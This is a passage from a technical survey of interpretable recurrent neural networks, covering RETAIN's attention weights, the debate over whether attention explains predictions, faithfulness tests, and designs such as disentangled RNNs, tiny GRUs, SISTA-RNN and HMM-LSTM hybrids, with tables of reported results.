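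A code can have a contribution of zero and still affect the prediction. A code with the embedding (0.8, −1) at the second visit would add 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 to the bracketed part of the formula, but it would still be an input to both recurrent networks and could change every weight. RETAIN's formula leaves out a code's effect on $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, just as the signal-take-all rule leaves out an input's effect on the gates.

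Reversing the order of the visits lowered the prediction from 24.7% to 9.0%, or by 1.2 on the log-odds scale. This change came entirely from the attention weights. The patient's codes, their embeddings and the output layer were the same in both versions, and steps 1, 4 and 5 ignore the order of the visits because a sum is the same in any order. RETAIN's advantage over a model that ignores order therefore comes from the two recurrent networks, and the formula does not explain how they work.

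The medication experiment supports the same conclusion. The added drugs had negative contributions of their own, and they also lowered the contributions of valve disease and the irregular heartbeat at the last visit. Someone who read only the drugs' own contributions would therefore have misjudged their effect. To learn a code's effect, one has to remove it and rerun the whole model, as with any other network.

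### Attention over recurrent states

Unlike RETAIN, most networks with attention do not compute their output as an exact sum over inputs. They run a recurrent network over a text, compute a weight $\alpha_t$ for each hidden state $h_t$, and predict from the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heatmap over the words and treated the heatmap as an explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice with bidirectional LSTMs on text classification, question answering and natural language inference.

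They reasoned that attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with the size of gradient × input, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and with the change in output when a word is left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on the order of about 70% of pairs. The table gives the average τ, as a range where the two classes differ. The averaging network has no recurrence, so each of its states depends on only one word.

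| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, averaging network | Leaving out a word, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions with one supporting fact | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |

Low agreement alone doesn't show that the attention weights are wrong, since gradient × input is also sometimes wrong. But gradient scores and scores from leaving out words agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. The averaging network's high agreement with the gradient is partly a result of its design. A word can affect the output only through its own state, so its gradient is proportional to its attention weight. In an LSTM, a word also affects the states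 of its neighbours, so the weight on its own state reflects only part of its effect on the output.

Jain and Wallace also tested whether different weights would have led to a different prediction. In one negative film review, the LSTM put most of its attention on "waste" and scored the review 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. When they moved the attention to "was" and left everything else unchanged, the score was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They found similar cases across their datasets and concluded that if two heatmaps give the same prediction, neither can be taken to show which words were responsible.

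### Attention on clinical notes

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the tests on hospital notes. Some tasks used intensive care notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions a patient had. The others used the records of 7,174 hip or knee surgery patients to predict readmission for complications. The table shows the AUC for each task.

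| Task | Logistic regression | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Attention replaced after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 25 conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Attention raised the LSTM's AUC by 0.08 to 0.13, but the attention weights' correlation with the gradient was again only 0.24 to 0.49. In most cases, Jain and colleagues could also find very different weights that left the prediction unchanged.

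For the last column, they replaced a trained LSTM's attention weights with weights based on the size of each word's coefficient in the logistic regression. These often differed considerably from the learned weights, but except for the 25 conditions, the AUC fell by 0.03 at most, and for knee surgery it rose. Only 48 knee patients in the test data had complications, so small differences there mean little. An LSTM can therefore need some form of attention but not the particular weights it learned.

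Logistic regression did about as well as the LSTM with attention on every task. For these notes, a hospital could use the linear model, whose coefficients show exactly how it computes a prediction, and avoid the question of what attention weights mean. Logistic regression would have been a poor choice for the heart failure data, where it performed far worse than RETAIN.

### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

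Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from these parameters and searched for new ones separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output, which makes its success unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

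They proposed several tests. One replaced the learned attention with equal weights for all states, to see whether a task needs attention. On two news datasets this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so they excluded both datasets from the debate. Another test used the LSTM's attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights mark important words, they should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores for both tests.

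| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Word network, equal weights | Word network, own weights | Word network, LSTM's weights | Word network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
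| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The word network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with those it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task.

The adversary in the last column is a complete LSTM that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. Its training loss for each text was

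$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where the first term measures the difference between the two predictions, the second the difference between the two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Unlike the search by Jain and Wallace, this has to work with one set of parameters for all texts.

On each of the four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found such an adversary, which matched the original LSTM's F1 score to within 0.01 and changed its predicted probabilities by 0.036 or less on average. The attention weights differed by 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. They also trained eight LSTMs with different random seeds to see how much attention varies without an adversary. It varied little on the film-review sentences, but for patients without diabetes it varied so much that the adversarial weights looked less remarkable.

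The adversary's weights guided the word network poorly, which Wiegreffe and Pinter count in attention's favour because ordinary training finds more useful weights. But the same results can also support Jain and Wallace. On IMDB, the word network had an F1 of only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, while the adversary itself had an F1 of 0.905. The adversary classified reviews as well as the original model while attending to words that were much less informative about sentiment. Its recurrent layers probably carried information from the more informative words to the states it attended to. If so, a heatmap of its attention would correctly show which states the model used but could mislead readers about which words mattered.

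Ordinary training does not reward an LSTM for hiding information in this way, but nothing in the architecture prevents it. The guide test shows that attention tends to fall on words that are useful for the task, but not which words a particular LSTM used. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that the adversaries are a reason for caution if one expects a single faithful explanation.

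The task also matters. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights had a much greater effect when an LSTM answered questions about news articles. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) likewise treats the conflicting results as a question of when attention is interpretable, and compares several kinds of language task.

### Making hidden states more distinct

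Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, looked for the reason that shuffled weights change so little. If all the hidden states are nearly the same, every weighted average of them is nearly the same too. They measured this with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states:

$$\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos\!\Big(h_t,\; \frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n} h_s\Big)$$

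Conicity is 1 when all the states point in the same direction. For $n$ perpendicular states of equal length, it is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.23 for a sentence of 19 words. In LSTMs trained on 12 datasets, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, far above the value for random vectors.

For example, the two states (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have a conicity of 0.98. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the average (1, 0.16), and swapping the weights gives (1, −0.16). With the perpendicular states (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap changes the average from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). Mohankumar and colleagues call high conicity one potential reason, and it is not a complete explanation. If the output layer multiplied the second number by 10 and ignored the first, swapping the weights in the first example would change the output from 1.6 to −1.6.

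They changed the LSTM in two ways. The orthogonal LSTM computes a hidden state $\hat h_t$ as usual and then removes the part that points in the same direction as the sum of the earlier states, $\bar h_t = \sum_{s<t} h_s$:

$$h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t^\top \bar h_t}{\bar h_t^\top \bar h_t}\,\bar h_t$$

If the first state is (1, 0) and the usual second state would be (0.9, 0.3), the network keeps only (0, 0.3). The diversity LSTM uses the standard equations, but its training loss also includes $\lambda$ times the conicity, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5 for most datasets. This encourages distinct states but does not enforce them. The table shows the accuracy of the three LSTMs in percent, then that of a network that processes words without context, then the conicity of the three LSTMs.

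| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, diversity | Accuracy, orthogonal | Accuracy, no context | Conicity, standard | Conicity, diversity | Conicity, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| IMDB film reviews | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Yelp | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
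| Amazon | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 87.88 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Anemia | 88.54 | 90.09 | 90.17 | 88.27 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Mohankumar and colleagues describe the modified LSTMs' accuracy as comparable to the standard LSTM's. This is true for most datasets, but the orthogonal version lost five percentage points on the diabetes dataset. On the film-review sentences, neither version beat the network without context, so the change may have removed whatever benefit the LSTM had gained from word order.

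The new models' attention made more sense to human readers. On Yelp, the standard LSTM put 28.6% of its attention on punctuation, which makes up only 11.0% of the tokens, while the new models largely ignored it. People asked to choose the better explanation preferred the diversity LSTM's attention in 72.3% of cases on Yelp, 62.2% on sentence inference, 88.4% on pairs of questions and 99.0% on simple question answering. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) adds that the diversity LSTM singled out shorter passages, with more focused attention.

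Human preference measures plausibility, so the more relevant result for faithfulness is that shuffling the weights now changed the output, as it should. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports that removing the states with the highest weights also changed the network's decision more easily than in the standard LSTM. But both tests concern the hidden states. An LSTM with perpendicular states still computes each state from all the earlier words, so a high weight on the state at "good" does not necessarily mean that "good" itself was decisive. The same paper mentions a remedy by Tutek and Snajder, who trained networks to keep each hidden state more closely tied to its own word.

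### Weights without a sign

An attention weight is never negative, so it doesn't show whether an input supports a prediction or counts against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They removed the input with the highest weight and checked whether the network became less confident, as expected if that input had supported the prediction. With raw attention, confidence rose in 31% of cases on Yelp and 28% on news articles for LSTMs and convolutional networks, and in 40% of cases for networks that answer questions about images, some of them Transformers. Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight reduced these figures to 2%, 3% and 6%, respectively.

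*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarizes an earlier experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words until the network changed its decision. Ranking words by attention combined with its gradient predicted their importance better than ranking them by attention alone.

These results are relevant to interpreting RETAIN. Choi and colleagues suggest finding the influential visits by looking for the largest $\alpha_j$, which is raw attention. The derivative of the score with respect to $\alpha_j$ is $w^\top(\beta_j \odot v_j)$. Multiplying it by $\alpha_j$ gives the sum of the code contributions at that visit, so RETAIN provides attention × gradient without extra computation. In the two-visit example, the second visit has a weight of 0.8 and a contribution of 2.4. If its contribution were −2.4, the weight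 could still be 0.8, and only the contribution would show that the visit lowered the risk.

### RETAIN for blood sugar

De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention*, used RETAIN to forecast the blood sugar of people with diabetes 30 minutes ahead. The inputs were three hours of glucose readings, carbohydrate intake and insulin doses. They replaced the output layer with one that predicts a number and tested the model on six people with type 2 diabetes and six with type 1. The table gives the root mean squared error in milligrams per decilitre.

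| Model | Type 2 | Type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 24.45 | 23.87 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 21.97 | 21.43 |
| LSTM | 19.27 | 19.68 |
| Convolutional network | 18.51 | 19.27 |
| RETAIN | 19.49 | 20.29 |

RETAIN was slightly less accurate than the other two neural networks but clearly more accurate than the tree models. Running the recurrent networks backward in time did not help, so De Bois and colleagues ran them forward. They see the direction as a choice to make for each task.

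Because contributions can be positive or negative and grow with the size of the forecast, averaging them over many forecasts can be misleading. De Bois and colleagues therefore divided the absolute value of each contribution by the sum of the absolute values, which gives every input a share between 0 and 1. From these shares they concluded that RETAIN does not use readings more than an hour old. They also found that after a meal or an insulin dose, the patient's state before the event became particularly important.

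The shares do not fully support the first conclusion. Older readings still enter both recurrent networks and can affect the weights on recent ones, so a share near zero means only that the old reading adds little to the final sum. Deleting the older readings and checking whether the forecasts get worse would show whether the conclusion is right.

### Attention in newer models

Recent studies mostly concern Transformers and other models without recurrence, so they are not direct evidence about RETAIN or LSTMs with attention. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations for models that recommend films and short videos from a person's history. The study took relevance scores from one model, masked groups of past events in a second model of the same design, and correlated the scores with the second model's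 output. A perfect method would give a correlation of −1, since masking the most important events should lower the prediction the most.

They trained the second model with some events already masked, so that masked histories would not be unusual inputs. This avoids one weakness of the ordinary deletion test, but the model being tested is no longer exactly the one that produced the explanation.

Following attention through the layers of a plain Transformer gave a correlation of +0.930 on one video dataset, so the events it ranked highest mattered least. For BERT4Rec, another Transformer, the same method gave −0.746 on that dataset and −0.944 on films. Attention × gradient and Integrated Gradients stayed below −0.9 for two of the Transformers in all settings. But for the plain Transformer, attention × gradient weakened to −0.308 when histories had 1,000 events. Pandey and colleagues attribute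 this to attention spreading almost evenly over long sequences.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why Transformer language models sometimes produce a word after being told not to use it. In the cases where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Average attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 for both outcomes. The paper describes attention as a routing signal, which shows where a model could draw information from but not how it uses that information.

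*CVTA* (2026), which presents an attention model for medical and other time series with irregular gaps, provides more favourable evidence. Setting the weights of the three most attended variables to zero and rescaling the rest raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 on a clinical dataset. The paper concludes that the attention weights are faithful. The increase shows that the model relies on those variables, but judging whether attention ranks them correctly also requires measuring how much the error rises when other variables lose their weights.

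Such results also depend on how inputs are removed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compares attention-based and gradient-based explanations of breast MRI scans. Two methods did best in the deletion test, but which of them came first depended on what replaced the deleted parts of the image.

### Evidence from clinical use

RETAIN was meant for doctors, so it matters whether its explanations improve their decisions. *Predicting Postoperative Hospital Stays Using Nursing Narratives* (2023) trained RETAIN on the nursing notes of 192 patients to predict hospital stays of ten days or more after surgery. The study tested the model on data outside the original set and compared its performance with a physician's assessment. That comparison measures forecast accuracy, and a forecast can be accurate even if its explanation is wrong.

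In *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification* (2026), reviewers rated the explanations themselves. The model is a graph network for patients recovering from rare diseases, not a version of RETAIN, but it also displays attention over time. The reviewers gave its attention maps moderate scores for clinical relevance and for how far they could guide action. Some maps highlighted features with no clear medical justification. The ratings alone cannot show whether the model relied on those features or the maps misrepresented it.

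Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, still recommend RETAIN-like models for cancer patients' records, because treatments and test results unfold over time. They acknowledge that the reliability of attention weights is disputed and that most evaluations test only whether an explanation looks plausible. They propose giving doctors case descriptions with the explanation randomly included or left out, and measuring how the doctors' treatment recommendations and confidence change.

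## Hidden states given a meaning in advance

RETAIN's final sum is easy to interpret, but the two recurrent networks that compute its weights are as hard to interpret as any others. Some designers restrict the recurrent state itself so that each part can represent only something they have chosen or can easily identify. This may reduce accuracy, and the trained state may still not represent what its designer intended.

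*Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to study how animals learn from reward. In each trial of the main task, a rat chooses left or right and either gets a reward or doesn't. The reward probabilities of the two sides drift separately, so the rat has to keep learning. Psychologists usually describe such behaviour with a cognitive model, a few equations for quantities that the animal might keep track of. Finding good equations takes a lot of trial and error. An ordinary RNN can learn to predict the rat's next choice without such equations, but it doesn't show what the rat keeps track of. The disentangled RNN is meant to learn equations that a person can read.

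### Information bottlenecks

The network has five state variables, and each has its own small feed-forward network that updates it. This update network reads the last choice, the last reward and the previous state, and outputs a target $u$ and a weight $w$. The new value of variable $i$ is

$$z^i_t = (1 - w^i_t)\,\tilde z^i_{t-1} + w^i_t\,u^i_t$$

If the old value is 0.5, the target 1 and the weight 0.3, the new value is 0.65. Another small network predicts the next choice from the five variables.

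The tilde marks a value that has passed through an information bottleneck, a channel that multiplies the value by a learned number $m$ and adds random noise with a learned variance $\sigma$. Each state variable has such a channel, and so does each of the seven inputs to each update network, which makes 40 in all. The training loss charges for every channel that carries information:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \beta \sum_{b} L_b, \qquad L_b = \sum_t \tfrac12\big(m_b^2 x_{b,t}^2 + \sigma_b - 1 - \ln \sigma_b\big)$$

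Here $x_{b,t}$ is the value entering channel $b$ at step $t$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the channel's output distribution and a standard normal distribution, which measures how much the two differ. The penalty is zero when $m = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. The channel then outputs only noise, and Miller and colleagues call it closed. An open channel has $m$ near 1 and little noise. With $m = 1$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and an input of 1, the penalty is 2.31 per step.

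The constant $\beta$ scales the penalty on information. At $\beta = 0.001$, that open channel adds about 0.002 to the loss in each trial, and at $\beta = 0.03$ it adds about 0.07. For comparison, a network that gives each side a probability of one half has a prediction loss of 0.69 per trial. A channel stays open only if its information reduces the prediction loss by more than the penalty, so training closes the variables that the network can do without.

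Miller and colleagues fix the form of the state but don't name its variables in advance. They interpret the trained network in two steps. First, they use the open channels to identify which variables carry information forward and what each one depends on. Then they plot each variable's new value against its old one, for every combination of choice and reward, to see its update rule.

### Strategies with a known answer

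To check this interpretation, Miller and colleagues trained the network on choices made by artificial agents whose equations they knew. The first agent used Q-learning, which keeps one value per side. After each trial, the value of the chosen side becomes 0.7 times its old value plus 0.3 times the reward, and the other value stays the same. If the chosen side's value is 0.5, a reward raises it to 0.65 and no reward lowers it to 0.35. The agent produced 1,000 sessions of 500 trials each.

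The trained network left two of its five variables open. Over time, these two variables closely followed the agent's two values, and each changed only after the agent chose that variable's side.

The second agent, an actor-critic, also has two variables. One is a running average of recent rewards from both sides. The other is the agent's preference between the sides, and its update depends on the choice, the reward and the first variable. The network recovered this structure too, including the one-way dependence between the variables. A third agent counted pulses on the left and right until the difference reached a limit. For this agent, the network kept a single variable, which stopped changing at the same limit.

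The number of open channels depends on $\beta$, so a researcher with real data needs a way to choose $\beta$. Miller and colleagues trained three networks at each of nine values of $\beta$ for each agent. High values gave networks that were too simple and predicted poorly, and low values gave networks with more open channels than the agent had terms. Among the networks that predicted well, the simplest had the right structure. A researcher can apply this rule without knowing the right structure in advance.

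These results are strong, but the agents were favourable cases. The Q-learning update equation has exactly the same form as the network's, with a weight of 0.3 and the reward as the target. The agents also had only one or two variables and supplied very large datasets.

The bottlenecks helped in a way that small size alone did not. Miller and colleagues trained ordinary GRUs with two units on the same data. These often separated the Q-learning agent's two values, but for the other two agents, each unit depended on the other unit and on every input.

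### Twenty rats

The correct equations for real rats are unknown, so Miller and colleagues compared their model's predictions with those of two others on sessions left out of training. They scored each model by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the choices the rat actually made. The other two models were an LSTM with tuned settings and the best known cognitive model of the same data. Researchers had built the cognitive model by hand from three components: a fast reward-seeking component, a slower one that repeats earlier choices, and a very slow one resembling the gambler's fallacy.

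Averaged over 20 rats, the disentangled network predicted about as well as the hand-built model at $\beta = 0.003$. At 0.001 it did slightly better and roughly equalled the LSTM, so the restrictions cost almost no accuracy there. The networks that Miller and colleagues actually explain, all from one example rat, used higher prices:

| $\beta$ | Open variables | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | Mixes seeking reward with repeating choices |
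| 0.01 | 2 | Adds a slower variable that only repeats choices |
| 0.003 | 3 | Adds a very slow variable that changes how the other two update |

The last network resembles the hand-built model, in which the slow component influences the choice directly, but here the slow component also alters the update rules of the other variables. Miller and colleagues don't know whether this matches any existing model. They also leave a full comparison of the 20 rats to later work, so it is unclear how many of the rats have networks this easy to read.

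The update plots describe the trained network accurately, since they come from running its own update rules. The plots do not show whether the rat's brain does anything similar, and Miller and colleagues call the network a generator of hypotheses that still need testing. They suggest looking for brain signals that follow the same course as the state variables, or setting a variable to zero in some trials to predict the effect of silencing the corresponding neurons.

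On a second task, in which rats judged whether more clicks came from the left or the right, some networks again learned familiar mechanisms. In one network, a second variable fell after every click and then recovered. While it was low, further clicks counted for less. Hand-built models of this task often include this effect, called sensory adaptation.

### Networks with one to four units

A simpler way to keep the state readable is to make it very small. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained GRUs, often with one to four units, to predict the choices of individual animals and people. They compared these networks with more than 30 classical models on the animal tasks and more than ten on the human tasks.

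Networks with two units best predicted the choices of two monkeys in a task where the better option switched from time to time. Two units were also enough for four rats in a two-stage task, where each choice usually led to a particular one of two places that might hold a reward. The networks needed four units for 17 mice in a version where the links between choices and places also changed. In all the animal datasets, a network with a given number of units outperformed every classical model with the same number of changing variables.

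Although the compared models have the same number of variables, a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, while the classical models have 2 to 10. Ji-An and colleagues therefore measured accuracy only on trials not used for training or choosing settings. They describe some gains as numerically modest. The networks also need more data, and overtook the classical models only after 500 to 3,000 trials per subject.

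People in such experiments usually complete far fewer trials. Ji-An and colleagues dealt with this by training one large network on all the subjects, then training a small network to imitate its predictions for each subject. For one mouse, this cut the number of trials needed to beat the best classical model from 3,000 to 350. For the human tasks, the best small networks had 5 to 20 units, which makes them harder to interpret, but networks with two to four units still beat classical models of equal size.

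With a single unit, one graph can show everything the network does. The horizontal axis is the current preference, $L = \ln(P_1/P_2)$, where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities of the two choices. The vertical axis is the change in $L$ after a trial, with one curve for each combination of choice and reward. In a model that assumes one option is always the better one, a missing reward counts as evidence for the other option. In the curves for one monkey, a missing reward instead moved the preference towards indifference, as in reinforcement learning. The curves were also bent in a way that implies the learning rate varies with the current preference, which none of the classical models included.

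The two-unit network for this monkey suggested another new rule. Suppose the two options have values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the monkey chooses the first without getting a reward. In standard models with forgetting, the 0.8 drifts towards zero, but in the network it drifted towards the other option's 0.3. Ji-An and colleagues tested the rule by adding it to a classical model, which then predicted better than the version with ordinary forgetting and nearly as well as the network. This is a much better check than a plausible graph, because the rule improved predictions outside the network it came from.

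They also used the graphs on an artificial agent, an RNN trained to earn rewards in the two-stage task. Earlier researchers had interpreted its behaviour as planning with a model of the task. Its graph looked more like Bayesian inference about which place was currently better.

On the 20 rats that Miller and colleagues studied, larger GRUs predicted up to half a percentage point better than two-unit GRUs. There is also nothing in a small GRU that encourages each unit to represent a single quantity, which explains why Miller and colleagues found units that mixed several. For their two-unit graphs, Ji-An and colleagues used a version of the GRU whose output layer connects each unit to one choice.

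### Layers as steps of an algorithm

Earlier designers fixed the meaning of the hidden state more completely. *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks Using Sequential Sparse Recovery* (Wisdom, Powers and colleagues, 2016) starts from a statistical model and turns an algorithm for fitting it into a network called SISTA-RNN.

The model concerns signals that change gradually, when only a few measurements of each are available. The measurements are $x_t = A y_t$ plus noise, where $y_t$ is the signal and $A$ a matrix with fewer rows than columns. The signal is a combination of patterns from a dictionary, $y_t = D h_t$, and only a few entries of $h_t$ differ from zero. Each signal is also roughly predictable from the previous one, $y_t \approx F y_{t-1}$. Recovering the signal means finding the $h_t$ that minimizes

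$$\tfrac12\lVert x_t - A D h_t\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert h_t\rVert_1 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\lVert D h_t - F D h_{t-1}\rVert_2^2$$

The first term penalizes disagreement with the measurements. The second sums absolute values, which favours zeros, and the third penalizes departures from the prediction.

The algorithm begins with the prediction from the previous step, $h^{(0)}_t = D^\top F D\,\hat h_{t-1}$, where $\hat h_{t-1}$ is the final estimate for that step. It then repeats this update:

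$$h^{(k)}_t = \mathrm{soft}_{\lambda_1/\alpha}\Big(h^{(k-1)}_t - \tfrac1\alpha D^\top(A^\top A + \lambda_2 I)D\,h^{(k-1)}_t + \tfrac1\alpha D^\top A^\top x_t + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{\alpha} D^\top F D\,\hat h_{t-1}\Big)$$

The function $\mathrm{soft}_b$ moves every number towards zero by $b$ and sets numbers with magnitude below $b$ to zero. The constant $\alpha$ controls the step size.

For a signal that is a single number, let $A = D = F = 1$, $\alpha = 4$, $\lambda_1 = 0.4$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$. If the previous estimate was 2 and the new measurement is 3, the first three updates give 2.15, 2.23 and 2.26, approaching the exact solution of 2.3. This solution lies between the prediction and the measurement, pulled slightly towards zero. If the previous estimate was 0 and the new measurement is 0.2, the estimate stays at exactly 0.

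Each update has the form of an RNN layer: matrix multiplications followed by a simple nonlinear function. SISTA-RNN stacks three of these layers and trains $A$, $D$, $F$, $\alpha$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ by gradient descent. Unlike in an ordinary stacked RNN, every layer directly receives the measurements and the final estimate from the previous time step. Each weight matrix is given by a known formula in the parameters of the statistical model.

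Wisdom and colleagues tested SISTA-RNN on photographs of 128 × 128 pixels, treating each column as a time step and giving the network 32 measurements per column. It reconstructed the images more accurately than both an LSTM and a generic three-layer RNN, and it trained much faster. However, its initial weights came from the working algorithm with tuned settings and a standard wavelet dictionary, while the other two networks started from random weights. Wisdom and colleagues suspect that this starting point explains the better performance, so the experiment does not show that the readable structure itself helped.

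The learned parameters then provided a test of the intended meaning:

| Parameter | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_1$, weight on having few patterns | 0.5 | 3.07 |
| $\lambda_2$, weight on the prediction | 1 | −0.04 |
| $\alpha$, inverse step size | 1 | 2.02 |

In the statistical model, $\lambda_2$ is proportional to the product of a variance and a precision, so it cannot be negative. After training it is negative, which taken literally means that the network slightly rewards departures from the prediction. The factor $\lambda_2/\alpha$ in the update rule has gone from 1 to −0.02, so the previous column now matters almost entirely as the starting point for the first layer. Wisdom and colleagues acknowledge that $\lambda_2$ has lost its interpretation and propose forcing it to stay nonnegative.

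The abstract nevertheless calls the weights "perfectly interpretable". This is true in the sense that each weight has a place in a formula, but training on reconstruction error does not keep the weights within the range where the formula describes a statistical model. Wisdom and colleagues also distinguish this kind of interpretability from human interpretability, and they hope to use the first as a basis for the second later. *Interpretable Deep Recurrent Neural Networks via Unfolding Reweighted $\ell_1$-$\ell_1$ Minimization* (2020) reports that a later network, derived from a related algorithm, also beat a generic RNN at reconstructing sequences of frames.

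### A hidden Markov model beside an LSTM

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, made only part of the network readable. A hidden Markov model (HMM) is always in one of a few states. One table gives the probability of moving from each state to every other state, and another gives the probability of each symbol in each state. Researchers can inspect both tables, much as they can inspect an automaton extracted from a trained network.

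In the hybrid, an HMM and a small LSTM read the same text. The output layer predicts the next character from the LSTM's hidden state and the current probabilities of the HMM's states. In the main version, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez train the HMM first, then train the LSTM to fill the gaps in the HMM's predictions. In the joint version, they train both at once.

The table gives the average log-likelihood per character (higher is better) for LSTMs with 5, 10 and 20 units. The hybrids have ten HMM states. On its own, a ten-state HMM scored −2.76 on the Linux source code and −2.69 on Shakespeare.

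| Model | Linux, 5 | Linux, 10 | Linux, 20 | Shakespeare, 5 | Shakespeare, 10 | Shakespeare, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM alone | −2.54 | −2.17 | −1.88 | −2.41 | −2.23 | −2.03 |
| Hybrid, HMM first | −2.33 | −2.14 | −1.87 | −2.30 | −2.19 | −2.05 |
| Hybrid, joint | −2.37 | −2.19 | −1.91 | −2.21 | −2.12 | −1.97 |

With five units, the main hybrid gives the correct character an average probability of 9.7% on Linux code, compared with 7.9% for the LSTM alone. The gain shrinks quickly as the LSTM grows, and in a few cases the hybrid is slightly worse. The hybrid loses little or no accuracy, but these models are tiny by the standards of language modelling.

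To see what each part had learned, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez coloured the text by HMM state and by clusters of LSTM states. On Linux code, the HMM separated the spaces in comments and indentation from other spaces, and grouped punctuation with brackets. The LSTM distinguished opening brackets from closing ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez report that on Shakespeare the HMM picked out some vowels and the LSTM did not. They take this as a sign that the LSTM did not relearn what the HMM had already learned.

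The HMM's tables help interpret only the HMM, which contributes little to the hybrid on text. With ten units, the LSTM alone comes within 0.03 of the hybrid on Linux code, while the HMM alone is 0.62 behind. To interpret the LSTM, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez had to use post hoc methods: clustering and decision trees that predict a unit's value from the preceding characters. Most of the ten units tracked comment symbols, so several units shared one feature even in this small network.

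On medical data, by contrast, the HMM did about as well alone as in a hybrid. The task was to predict heartbeats from six signals, such as an electrocardiogram. For a single patient, the HMM alone scored −0.34 and the best hybrid −0.33. Across several patients, the HMM, the LSTM and the hybrid all scored −0.54 on the unprocessed signals. The HMM would have been enough there, and its tables would have explained the whole prediction.

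### One hidden state per variable

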